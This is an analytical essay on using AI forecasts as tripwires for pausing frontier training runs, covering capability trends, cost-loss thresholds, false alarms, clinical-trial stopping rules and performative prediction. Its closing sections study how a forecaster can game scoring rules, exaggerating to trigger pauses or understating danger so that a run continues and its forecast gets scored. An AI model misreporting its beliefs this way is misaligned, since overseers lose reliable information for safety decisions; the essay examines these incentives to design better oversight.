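Forecasters can at least correct a consistent error. Todd writes that his forecasts improved once he stopped averaging between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one after it. But forecasters can also correct too far. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, checked its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that progress had been moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%.

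Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Their worst errors were about how soon models would gain particular abilities, and a lab's trigger would depend on forecasts of this kind.

### Extending a trend

The simplest way to forecast an ability is to measure it in successive models and extend the line. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If H is the current horizon, T the level of concern and D the doubling time, the wait is

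D × log₂(T / H).

For a threshold of 216 hours, T / H is 8, which takes three doublings, or 10.8 months.

This calculation is easy to automate, but the answer depends on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that revising the task set in January 2026 lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. Three doublings would take 327 days at the first rate and 267 at the second. This two-month difference is longer than the seven weeks left in the imagined training run.

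A trend in test scores may also overstate what models can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projected time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their internal use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the projections were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Both measures could be accurate, because everyday work is messier than a test with a checkable answer. The lab would need to decide which measure its threshold refers to.

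A lab can also use results from smaller models to draw the kind of compute curve that METR's sample policy calls for. This works best for quantities that change smoothly. Many dangerous abilities require a long chain of steps, and success at the whole chain can rise much more abruptly than success at each step. If a task has 20 independent steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it completes the task about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 95%, 36%. A lab that measured only completed tasks would see almost no success and then a sharp rise. It could measure success at each step instead, but only if it knew what the steps were.

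Tests can also miss rare harmful behaviour. Suppose a lab gives a model 10,000 test prompts and it never does anything harmful. If the true rate of harm is r, the chance of this clean result is (1 − r)^10,000, which stays above 5% as long as r is below about 3 in 10,000. The test therefore cannot rule out a rate of about 300 harmful responses per million conversations. To rule out rates above one in a million with the same confidence, the lab would need about three million clean tests, all resembling real use.

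Labs can run fewer tests by estimating how close the model came to a harmful answer in each one, then projecting how bad the worst case would be across many more prompts. This method assumes that the rarest cases follow the same pattern as the ones the lab has seen.

Ordinary forecasting scores are not much help in judging forecasts of rare disasters. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p makes the average Brier score worse by (p − q)². A forecast of 0.1% for a 1% danger is wrong by a factor of ten but worsens the score by less than 0.0001 points, so a system could top a leaderboard while making this mistake every time.

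### Models that beat the trend

Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the model was much better at exploiting software flaws than earlier progress had suggested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. A lab extending this trend would have expected the same level of skill around November. If it had planned to start preparing six months beforehand, it would have begun around May, after the model was finished.

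An early internal version of Mythos Preview was about as good at cyber tasks as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was only two or three months ahead of trend. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners was much stronger. So when a lab updates its forecast during training, test scores from the unfinished model may not show how far ahead of trend the final one will be.

Whether a model breaks a trend can also depend on which companies' models are used to draw it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, describes a disagreement over Mythos's general ability. Naam calculated that Mythos was well above the trend line for Anthropic's earlier models, but only because Anthropic had moved from behind OpenAI to slightly ahead. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that this analysis meant much.

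Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is a more recent case. Epoch AI (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts many benchmarks on one scale, and beat the earlier trend. The previous record was 169, and the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score within days.

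A model that stays on trend can still cause trouble suddenly. Wiblin points out in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that a straight line on a graph is compatible with a huge jump in practical impact. A model might improve by the usual amount and become just good enough to complete an attack that every earlier model failed to finish.

### Why good scores on news questions may not carry over

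The imagined lab's forecast is conditional on training continuing as planned. About a year before Alexander's November 2026 article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters.

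Conditional questions can also mislead. A lab that asks how likely an accident is if it pauses for a month may not learn what the pause would change. It might pause only when things already look bad, so accidents could be more common after pauses even if pausing prevents some of them. To study this, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows, which a lab cannot do in the real world.

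There are also few past cases to test these forecasts against. Tesla reports its deliveries every quarter, but a lab may train only a few frontier models a year. Suppose a system gives each of ten training runs a 20% chance of producing a dangerous model, and two of them do. That result matches the forecasts, but if the true chance had been 40% each time, two or fewer dangerous models would still turn up about one time in six. The lab could collect years of results without learning whether the forecasts were half as high as they should have been.

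It can be hard to establish how dangerous an AI model is even after it is finished. In May 2026, 21 organisations together reported 262% more serious software vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. Epoch AI could not tell how much of this was due to Mythos Preview's skill and how much to a surge in spending on the search for vulnerabilities. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from Mythos Preview. If experts cannot agree on what a finished model has changed, they will struggle to judge whether a forecast of those changes was accurate.

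The speed of AI research is similarly uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A year of progress at the earlier rate would take about nine months at the low end of that range and four at the high end. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations. METR was estimating progress that had already happened, so a forecast of future progress would be more uncertain.

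A lab might try to make up for the shortage of cases by backtesting, which means asking the system to "predict" past events. But the model may have seen the answer in its training data, or may find it in an article published after the event. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times controlled for this when it tested an AI system on US interest-rate decisions, and found that the system only matched the market. The problem could be worse inside a lab, because a forecaster built on the company's latest model may have learned from documents about the runs it is supposed to predict. Live tournaments avoid this problem, but the lab has to wait for the results.

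Finally, the tests are becoming saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer distinguish between them. Several of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the models until new benchmarks appeared. As of Epoch AI's analysis in June, there was still no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code. A forecaster that relies on saturated tests would see progress appear to level off just as the models became more dangerous.

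METR has had to keep replacing its tasks for the same reason. Early in 2026, Ajeya Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that it was no longer very plausible that AI agents would still fail about half of 24-hour software tasks by the end of the year. She also expected her colleagues at METR to struggle to make tasks hard enough to find the agents' limit. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours looks close to the outcome she doubted, but it comes from a new and harder set of tasks. Her forecast can't be cleanly checked without the old tasks or harder ones just like them.

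AI could help by designing better tests, but METR's November results were discouraging. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to invent new evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Judging whether evidence is relevant, or whether a test measures the right thing, is closer to these tasks than to coding. These limits would apply even if every model performed as well as it could on every test.

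### The comparison with human forecasters

Most of these problems affect human forecasters too. Human experts have the same few cases, saturated tests and vague definitions of danger to work with, and their forecasts of AI progress were often worse than a simple trend line. Sempere (2023) warned in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that excellent forecasters were an imperfect fit for long-term questions, before AI systems could match them. A lab that rejects AI forecasts as unreliable still has to decide whether to continue training, and it will probably rely on its executives' opinions, which are rarely scored for accuracy.

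This is a good reason to use AI forecasts alongside human ones. It gives less support to the first premise, which requires forecasts accurate enough to act on, because two equally good forecasters can both miss the danger. The accuracy needed depends on how much harm a false alarm or a missed danger would do.

People also have advantages that the tournament scores don't measure. They cannot have memorised the outcome of a training run that finished after they made their forecast, and superforecasters can object to badly worded questions.

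Before it has a dangerous model, a lab could test whether an AI system's speed and wider reading make up for this. The system could forecast the next week's test scores every night, and the lab could compare those forecasts with the results and with its researchers' guesses. A twelve-week run would produce hundreds of scored predictions, enough to show how well the system predicts scores during training, but the lab would still have to decide which scores meant danger.

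## How certain a forecast must be before a pause is justified

The right limit depends on how much would be lost by pausing and how much harm the pause would prevent, and a more accurate forecast can't settle either. A board that sets its limit at 20%, as the imagined lab's did, is making a claim about how the two compare, even if nobody has done the calculation.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a standard method for choosing such a limit. Suppose that a pause costs C whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of L if it is. With a probability p of danger, pausing costs C and continuing costs pL on average. Pausing is therefore the cheaper choice when

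p > C / L.

*GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, traces this rule to work from 1952 and 1977, and notes that unlikely extreme weather is often worth preparing for. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the rule to deciding whether to review an answer before releasing it. If the answer has a 30% chance of being faulty, a review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%.

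A limit of 20% thus means that the board considers the danger five times as bad as the pause. L is the expected harm from a model that can do AI research unaided, which is the ability the lab is forecasting. Such a model might never cause a disaster. Suppose it has a 5% chance of causing one 100 times as bad as the pause. Then L is 0.05 × 100 = 5 times C, and 20% is the right limit. If the disaster would be 10,000 times as bad, the limit drops to 0.2%, and ordinary accuracy scores are not a useful check on the forecaster at such a low probability.

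Karnofsky proposes a similar test for choosing tripwires. In principle, the expected damage the safeguards prevent should outweigh their downsides, including delays to beneficial uses of AI.

*Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes comparing a forecast directly with C/L as taking it "at face value". If events that the forecasting system rates at 10% actually happen 20% of the time, a lab with a C/L of 20% should pause when the system reports 10%. Forecasters have underestimated AI progress often enough that correcting for such errors matters.

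### What the rule leaves out

The simple rule assumes that a pause removes the danger completely. *Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* (2015) gives a version for actions that only reduce the loss. Let M be what the lab still loses if it pauses and the danger is real, including the cost of the pause. The limit becomes

C / (L + C − M).

If C = 1, L = 5 and a pause prevents 60% of the loss, then M = 1 + 2 = 3, and the limit rises from 20% to 33%. The imagined lab's 27% forecast would no longer justify a pause.

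How much a pause prevents depends on what the lab does with the time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a pause in capability research during which existing models stay in use. The value of a month is

mA − w,

where m is the rate at which safety research reduces later danger, A is the danger still ahead, and w is the monthly danger of running the current model. Gan's scenario lasts 18 months, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At the start, A is 1.386, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a month's pause is worth 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 ≈ 0.117. By month 16 the value is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little development left for new safety knowledge to protect. If the lab gives all its computing power to customers during the pause, pausing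 stops being worthwhile about a month sooner.

These numbers are based on judgements by the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and nobody has measured how productive safety research is. But the model shows why a late alarm may justify a pause less than an early one, even if its probability is higher.

The lab can also wait for better evidence. Suppose that tonight's forecast is 27%, C is 1 and L is 5, and a test due in three days will show for certain whether the finished model would be dangerous. Pausing now means a loss of 1. Waiting means an average loss of 0.27, because the lab will pause only if the test is positive, plus any harm that occurs in the meantime. With seven weeks of training left and a model that still fails most tests, that harm is probably small. The case for waiting is much weaker if no decisive test is coming. Managers also can't justify a delay by saying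 that they expect the estimate to fall, because that would mean tonight's estimate is already too high.

People will also disagree about C and L. *Policy Implications of Statistical Estimates* (2020) notes that a policy may cost a policymaker and the public different amounts, and suggests working out the decision for a range of C/L ratios. A forecast of 27% justifies a pause for anyone who puts C/L below 0.27. Shareholders who would pay for the delay and members of the public who would suffer the disaster could easily reach opposite conclusions.

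Older industries have not agreed on how much risk is acceptable either. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey of safety rules in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

Finally, a rival may continue development during the pause. If there is an even chance that the rival would cause the same disaster anyway, a pause prevents only half the expected loss, and the limit doubles to 40%. Koessler and colleagues warn that this reasoning could lead each company to behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

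Gan treats the rival's progress as a deadline and asks whether a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling on monthly danger and a delay of at most 12 months. Without safety research, the danger from the scenario's final model would be 57 times over the ceiling. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, closing that gap takes at least 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no schedule can meet both limits.

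### Why a good alarm is usually false

Suppose that danger is present in 5% of model generations. A warning system catches 90% of the real cases and raises a false alarm in 10% of the safe ones. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true ones. Out of 10,000 generations, 500 would be dangerous, and 450 of those would set off the alarm. So would 950 of the 9,500 safe ones. The chance that an alarm is real is

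450 / (450 + 950) ≈ 32%.

When the system stays silent, the chance of danger is 50 / 8,600, or about 0.6%.

Two alarms in three are false because safe generations are much more common than dangerous ones. The same system's alarms would be right 8% of the time if only 1% of generations were dangerous, and 69% of the time if 20% were.

Pausing on every alarm can still be the right policy. If L is 5C, the limit is 20%, well below 32%. In units of C, never pausing would cost 500 × 5 = 2,500. Pausing on every alarm would cost 1,650, with 1,400 for the pauses and 250 for the 50 missed dangers. A perfect forecaster would reduce the cost to 500, so the system achieves 850 of a possible saving of 2,000, or about 43%. This share is called relative economic value, and *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) uses it to judge warnings of ice on roads.

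The alarm is useful only when L is between about 3 and 172 times C. Below that range, the lab should continue even if the alarm sounds. Above it, the lab should pause even if the alarm is silent, because the remaining 0.6% chance of danger is too high.

The lab's staff will see only a handful of alarms, not 1,400. At four model generations a year, a false alarm would come about every two and a half years and a real one about every five and a half. There is a 31% chance that the first three alarms would all be false. After three expensive, unnecessary pauses, staff would reasonably suspect the system was broken, even though it was working as designed. If they then overrode half of all alarms at random, they would lose half the saving.

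A lab could tell staff beforehand that most alarms will be false. It could also make the first response less disruptive. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a threshold might trigger further tests or a notice to the board. Suppose the lab runs a second test after each alarm, as accurate as the first and with unrelated errors, and pauses only if both are positive. It would pause 500 times instead of 1,400, and 81% of the pauses would be justified. But it would miss 95 dangerous models instead of 50. The second test is therefore worth adding only if missing a dangerous model does less harm than about 20 pauses.

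### How early the lab must start

A trigger also has to leave time to act. Take the 27-hour time horizon and 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported, and suppose that a lab sets its danger level at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. This example is illustrative too. If the trend continues, the wait is

3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 9.2 months.

Safeguards that take six months to build must therefore be under way in just over three months, when the horizon will be about 50 hours. In general, if the danger level is T, the safeguards take B months and the doubling time is D months, work must start at a horizon of

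T / 2^(B/D).

Now suppose the lab starts at 50 hours as planned, but the doubling time then drops to 2.5 months. The horizon reaches 160 hours in 4.2 months, and the safeguards arrive nearly two months late. The lab must pause until they are ready or go on without them. To have them ready in time, it would have had to start at about 30 hours, less than three weeks after the first measurement.

A speed-up of this size, a factor of 1.44, is plausible. It is near the low end of METR's range for how much progress at Anthropic had already accelerated, and Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

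The starting point is uncertain as well. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 27 hours might then actually be 62 hours, and the lab would already have missed its starting point. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

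This is a reason to set an earlier trigger for preparing than for pausing. If preparation costs a tenth as much as a pause and would prevent the same loss, the cost-loss rule justifies preparing at a probability of 2%, compared with 20% for pausing. Karnofsky reserves tripwires for safeguards that are costly or slow to build, because a developer can add quick, cheap safeguards as soon as a risk seems at all plausible.

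### Fixed rules and judgement in clinical trials

The lab could apply its limit mechanically or treat it as advice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) favours clear thresholds, so that the decision to pause is unambiguous. Koessler and colleagues agree that fixing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that the risk it found was acceptable. But they think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to be the only basis for a decision, and warn that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates.

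Medical researchers face a similar choice when they look at the results of an unfinished trial. Each look adds to the risk of a false positive, so two looks that each accept a 5% risk carry a combined risk of about 8%. The *Protocol for a randomised controlled trial of treatment of asymptomatic candidiasis*, a study on preventing premature births, keeps the total at 5% by requiring much stronger evidence halfway through (p = 0.0031) than at the end (p = 0.0497).

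The imagined lab checks its forecast on each of the run's 84 nights. If the forecast has a 1% chance each night of wrongly rising above 20%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99^84, or 57%. Requiring two such nights in a row would cut this to less than 1% and delay a pause by only a day. But this works only if errors on successive nights are unrelated, and they won't be if the system misreads the same training logs every night.

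Clinical trials combine numerical limits with an independent committee that can see the interim results. In *The REstart or STop Antithrombotics Randomised Trial (RESTART)*, a trial of drugs against blood clots for people who have had a brain haemorrhage, the committee's chairman receives those results in strict confidence. As a guide, the committee looks for a difference of at least three standard errors before it recommends a change. This threshold is high enough that it matters little how often the committee checks the results. Under the plan for another trial, *Tranexamic acid for the prevention of postpartum bleeding in women with anaemia*, the criteria for proof cannot be "specified by a purely mathematical stopping rule", although such rules strongly influence them.

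Some trials set more definite limits. *Perioperative systemic therapy and cytoreductive surgery with HIPEC versus upfront cytoreductive surgery* describes a bowel-cancer trial that stops after its first 80 patients if fewer than half of those on the new treatment complete the planned surgery, or if their rate of major complications is at least 20% higher. A steering committee still makes the final decision, but it must tell the ethics committee whenever it does not follow the monitoring committee's advice.

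Committees can also act on harm without a statistical criterion, as in *Evaluating pharmacological THRomboprophylaxis in Individuals undergoing superficial endoVEnous treatment*, a trial of drugs to prevent blood clots after vein treatment. Its independent committee can call for a stop on safety grounds at any time, and the trial's steering committee then has to endorse the decision.

A lab could copy much of this procedure. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for writing trial protocols, recommends that researchers state in advance who will see the interim results, the stopping guidelines, the committee's degree of independence, and who makes the final decision. But the three-standard-error threshold is a poor model for a lab. Researchers set it high partly because stopping a trial early can leave doctors without a clear answer. A lab that stops too early loses some weeks,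 but stopping too late may harm people who never agreed to take part. A lab also has no control group and only one run to judge.

### Acting unless danger can be ruled out

Non-inferiority trials reverse the burden of proof. Researchers start by assuming that a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, and must show that it is not. *Active management of the third stage of labour without controlled cord traction* uses this design to test whether birth attendants can safely skip one step in delivering the placenta.

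Under a rule-out trigger, the lab acts unless it can show that the danger is absent, as OpenAI did with Astra in 2026. Suppose the imagined lab's estimate of 12% had a plausible range of 4% to 30%. Under the ordinary rule, the lab compares 12% with the limit and continues training. Under a rule-out trigger, it compares 30% with the limit, so it would have stopped training a month before the alarm.

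A stricter standard reduces missed dangers but increases false alarms. Suppose it stops 99% of dangerous models but clears only 60% of safe ones. The table shows the results for the same 10,000 generations as before, assuming that a pause prevents the whole loss and that extra tests cost nothing.

| Rule | Pauses | Dangerous models missed | Total cost if L = 5C | Total cost if L = 100C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
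| Never pause | 0 | 500 | 2,500 | 50,000 |
| Pause if two tests agree | 500 | 95 | 975 | 10,000 |
| Pause on any alarm | 1,400 | 50 | 1,650 | 6,400 |
| Pause unless danger is ruled out | 4,295 | 5 | 4,320 | 4,795 |
| Always pause | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Under the rule-out standard, nearly nine in ten pauses are unnecessary. The standard is therefore worse than never pausing when L is 5C, but it is the best rule in the table when L is 100C.

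The two kinds of trigger also give labs opposite incentives for testing. A lab with weak tests finds little evidence of danger, so an ordinary trigger lets it continue and gives it a reason not to test thoroughly. Under a rule-out trigger, the lab has a reason to build better tests because weak ones keep it paused. But it also has a reason to lower its standard for ruling out danger, so it has to decide before the run how much evidence will be enough.

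## Why a forecast that triggers a pause can defeat itself

A forecast that can stop the work changes the chance of danger, but the cost-loss rule treats that chance as fixed. Suppose the imagined lab asks its system how likely the rest of the training run is to cause a serious accident. The chance is 10% if the lab continues and 1% if it pauses, and the board has agreed to pause at any forecast of 5% or more.

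If the system forecasts a risk of 5% or more, the lab pauses and the risk becomes 1%. If it forecasts less than 5%, the lab continues and the risk is 10%. No forecast can therefore be correct, even if the system has perfect information about the run and the board. This is a problem for the second premise, which requires the forecast to stay informative once a pause depends on it.

### When a correct forecast exists

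The problem is much older than AI. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast could not be right, because people would act on it and change the economy. A forecaster could try to allow for this reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, and so on without end.

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a forecaster can sometimes escape this regress. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year in a paper on election forecasts. Let R(f) be the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes the forecast f. The forecast is correct if

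f = R(f),

which mathematicians call a fixed point. At least one fixed point exists if the outcome stays within set bounds and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

Simon's argument can be shown on a square graph, with the forecast on the horizontal axis and the outcome on the vertical axis. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, and any unbroken curve from the left edge to the right must touch it somewhere. The board's tripwire breaks the curve. The curve stays level at 10% until the forecast reaches 5%, then drops to 1%, jumping from above the diagonal to below it without touching it.

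A gradual response removes the jump. If the lab slows its work in proportion to the forecast, the risk in percentage points might be

R(f) = 10 − 0.9f.

A forecast of zero leaves the risk at 10%, while a forecast of 10% leads the lab to pause fully, which cuts the risk to 1%. The fixed point, where the forecast equals the resulting risk, is 10 / 1.9, or about 5.3%. At that forecast, the lab makes slightly more than half of its full response.

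The gradual rule makes the forecast correct, but the lab accepts a risk of 5.3% when it could have had 1%. If the benefits of a full pause outweigh its drawbacks, and both are proportional to how much the lab pauses, then half a pause is a mistake.

A board that uses its discretion may also smooth out the jump. Suppose its chance of pausing rises steadily from zero at a forecast of 4% to 100% at 6%. A forecast of about 5.1% would then be correct, but at that forecast the board would pause only 55% of the time, so its decision would be close to random.

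The forecaster also has to find the fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after people react to it. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that this requires knowing how people will react, including how much they will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone finding it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) shows that in some otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

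Trial and error can work if the reaction is weak enough. Under the gradual rule, a system that starts with a forecast of 10% and then always forecasts the risk that its last forecast produced would report 10%, 1%, 9.1%, 1.8% and so on. It would need 22 corrections to get within half a percentage point of 5.3%. With the discretionary board, the same method would swing between 10% and 1% forever, because each correction overshoots.

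### Forecasters that change their own data

In 2020, Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues brought this problem into machine learning under the name performative prediction. Their framework covers any model whose predictions change the data it predicts. For example, when a traffic service reports that a road is quiet, drivers take that road and make it busy. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model to the world, and the world changes when they use the model.

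Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two standards for such a model. It is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the outcomes it has produced. They compare this to an echo chamber, since the data never give a reason to change the model. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest possible error after accounting for its own effect on outcomes. A model can therefore reduce its error by learning about the world as it is, or by steering the world towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

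*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a forecaster who may randomise can always produce calibrated forecasts, even when the reaction to them has a jump in it. In the accident example, the system could choose at random between forecasts of 4.9% and 5.1%, so that the lab pauses five times in nine. The average risk would then be (5 × 1% + 4 × 10%) / 9 = 5%, and the system would look perfectly calibrated to anyone who rounds its forecasts to the nearest whole percent.

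Yet these forecasts would be useless. The risk on any given run is either 1% or 10%, but the lab can't tell which from a forecast of "about 5%", and a random number determines whether it pauses. Perdomo proves that this can happen in general, and that calibrated forecasts may explain none of the variation in outcomes. A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster with power over pauses is helping.

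### What the scoring rewards

Labs can reward forecasters for accuracy with a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes the forecast cannot affect the event, an assumption one paper stated explicitly in 1956.

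The assumption matters because of how the score works. If an event has a true chance q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second measures the error in the forecast. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the second part, so the best strategy is to report an honest forecast. If the forecast changes q, the forecaster can reduce the first part too.

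Under the gradual rule, the honest forecast of 5.3% has an expected score of 0.050, where lower is better. A forecast of 10% triggers a full pause, which reduces the risk to 1%. That forecast is ten times too high, yet its expected score is much better, at 0.018. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explained that the forecaster gains points both for accuracy and for making the outcome more predictable.

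Exaggeration makes the lab safer here, but the scoring rule doesn't measure whether a pause is worth its drawbacks, and in other settings it can score a forecast that leads to disaster as highly as one that averts it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react to the prediction, and in the paper's example forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all prove correct. By the formula above, 10% and 90% earn the same expected score, so the scoring rule doesn't favor the 10% forecast, under which the bank would probably survive.

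Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report gets the best expected score) can give its best score to a forecast that isn't self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent. In their simple simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions, they can design rules that bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one if the forecaster's influence is bounded. They show that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) offers another class of rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

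A lab that trains its forecaster on outcomes has the same problem, even if the forecaster isn't trying to manipulate anyone. If the lab rewards the system for its scores on live forecasts about the lab's own runs, training reinforces whatever earned good scores, including forecasts that made events predictable by triggering a pause. A scoring rule designed for this problem could help with yes-or-no forecasts, but the standard training loss for language models would not, because it is a strictly proper score with the sign reversed.

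The training method can also matter. Oesterheld and colleagues find that several procedures, including repeated retraining on the latest outcomes, lead to forecasts at or near a fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, study a related technique that gives the forecaster no credit during training for its influence on the outcome. A lab could also train only on events that its forecasts never affected, such as elections and share prices, though skill on these questions may not carry over to AI.

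None of these methods can find a fixed point that doesn't exist. Under the hard tripwire, 1,000 forecasts of 10% would lead to 1,000 pauses and only about ten accidents. The usual correction for overconfidence would then reduce the next forecast from 10% to 1%, and the lab would go ahead with a dangerous run. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where a timely prediction of illness helps doctors prevent it and can make the model look less accurate. A lab that retrains its forecaster must therefore record which outcomes followed a pause.

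### The same problem in economics

Central banks face this difficulty when they use other people's forecasts to set policy. If a bank always brings inflation back to 2%, honest forecasters will always predict 2%, and their forecasts will no longer show when the bank needs to act. Bernanke and Woodford (1997), in *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, found that strictly targeting private forecasts typically rules out a rational expectations equilibrium, a state in which people's expectations match how the economy then behaves. They concluded that private forecasts may contain useful information, but that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy.

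Market prices can lose information in the same way. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) consider a company board that uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. A company might be worth 60 under a bad chief executive and 80 under a replacement. If investors expect the board to make the change, the shares trade at 80. A company that is already worth 80 under an adequate chief executive trades at the same price, so the board can't tell from the price whether a replacement is needed.

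The board can solve this if its own information is accurate enough. If it can estimate the company's underlying value to within 9, it can tell 60 from 80 and use the price to refine its estimate. If its margin of error is more than 10, the ranges around 60 and 80 overlap. Bond and colleagues find that boards with moderately good information may replace too many executives, and that with poor information the model may have no equilibrium. They interpret the lack of an equilibrium as a breakdown in trading, because dealers who quoted a price would lose money.

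A forecast therefore works best alongside a lab's own capability tests and is a poor substitute for them. A lab with weak tests has the most to gain from an outside forecast, but it is also the least able to tell whether the number is low because the run is safe or because the run is dangerous and the lab is expected to stop it.

Bond and colleagues also suggest a market that pays out if the board intervenes. A lab could copy this by asking its forecaster how likely a pause is. The answer would help the lab interpret an accident forecast of 2.8%, which could come from a fairly safe run that the lab will certainly continue. It could also come from the dangerous run in the first example with an 80% chance of a pause, since 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The lab could distinguish the two because the forecast chance of a pause would be 0% for the safe run and 80% for the dangerous one.

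### Asking what would happen without a pause

A more direct remedy is to ask, "How likely is a serious accident if we do not pause?" In the first example the answer is 10%, both before and after the lab pauses. The board compares this with its 5% limit and stops the run without making the forecast false. If it also asks about the risk with a pause, it can estimate how much the pause would reduce the risk. Abaluck's forecasts and the imagined lab's original estimate of 27% are already conditional in this way.

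Conditional forecasts avoid the contradiction, but a pause leaves them unscored because the lab never sees what would have happened without it. If 90 of 100 forecasts fall below the limit and ten exceed it, the forecaster's entire track record comes from the 90 runs the lab allowed to continue. The forecaster could have an excellent record and still be badly wrong about the other ten.

The missing scores also give the system a reason to lie. Suppose the imagined lab's system believes that the chance of a dangerous model is 27%, and the limit is 20%. An honest forecast stops the run, so it is never scored. A forecast of 19% lets the run continue and has an expected Brier score of 0.20. If the lab counts unscored forecasts as zero, a perfect score, the system does better by raising the alarm. If the lab counts them as 0.25, the score for always answering 50%, the system does better by forecasting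 19%. Any fixed number will reward unnecessary alarms in some cases or forecasts that understate the danger in others.

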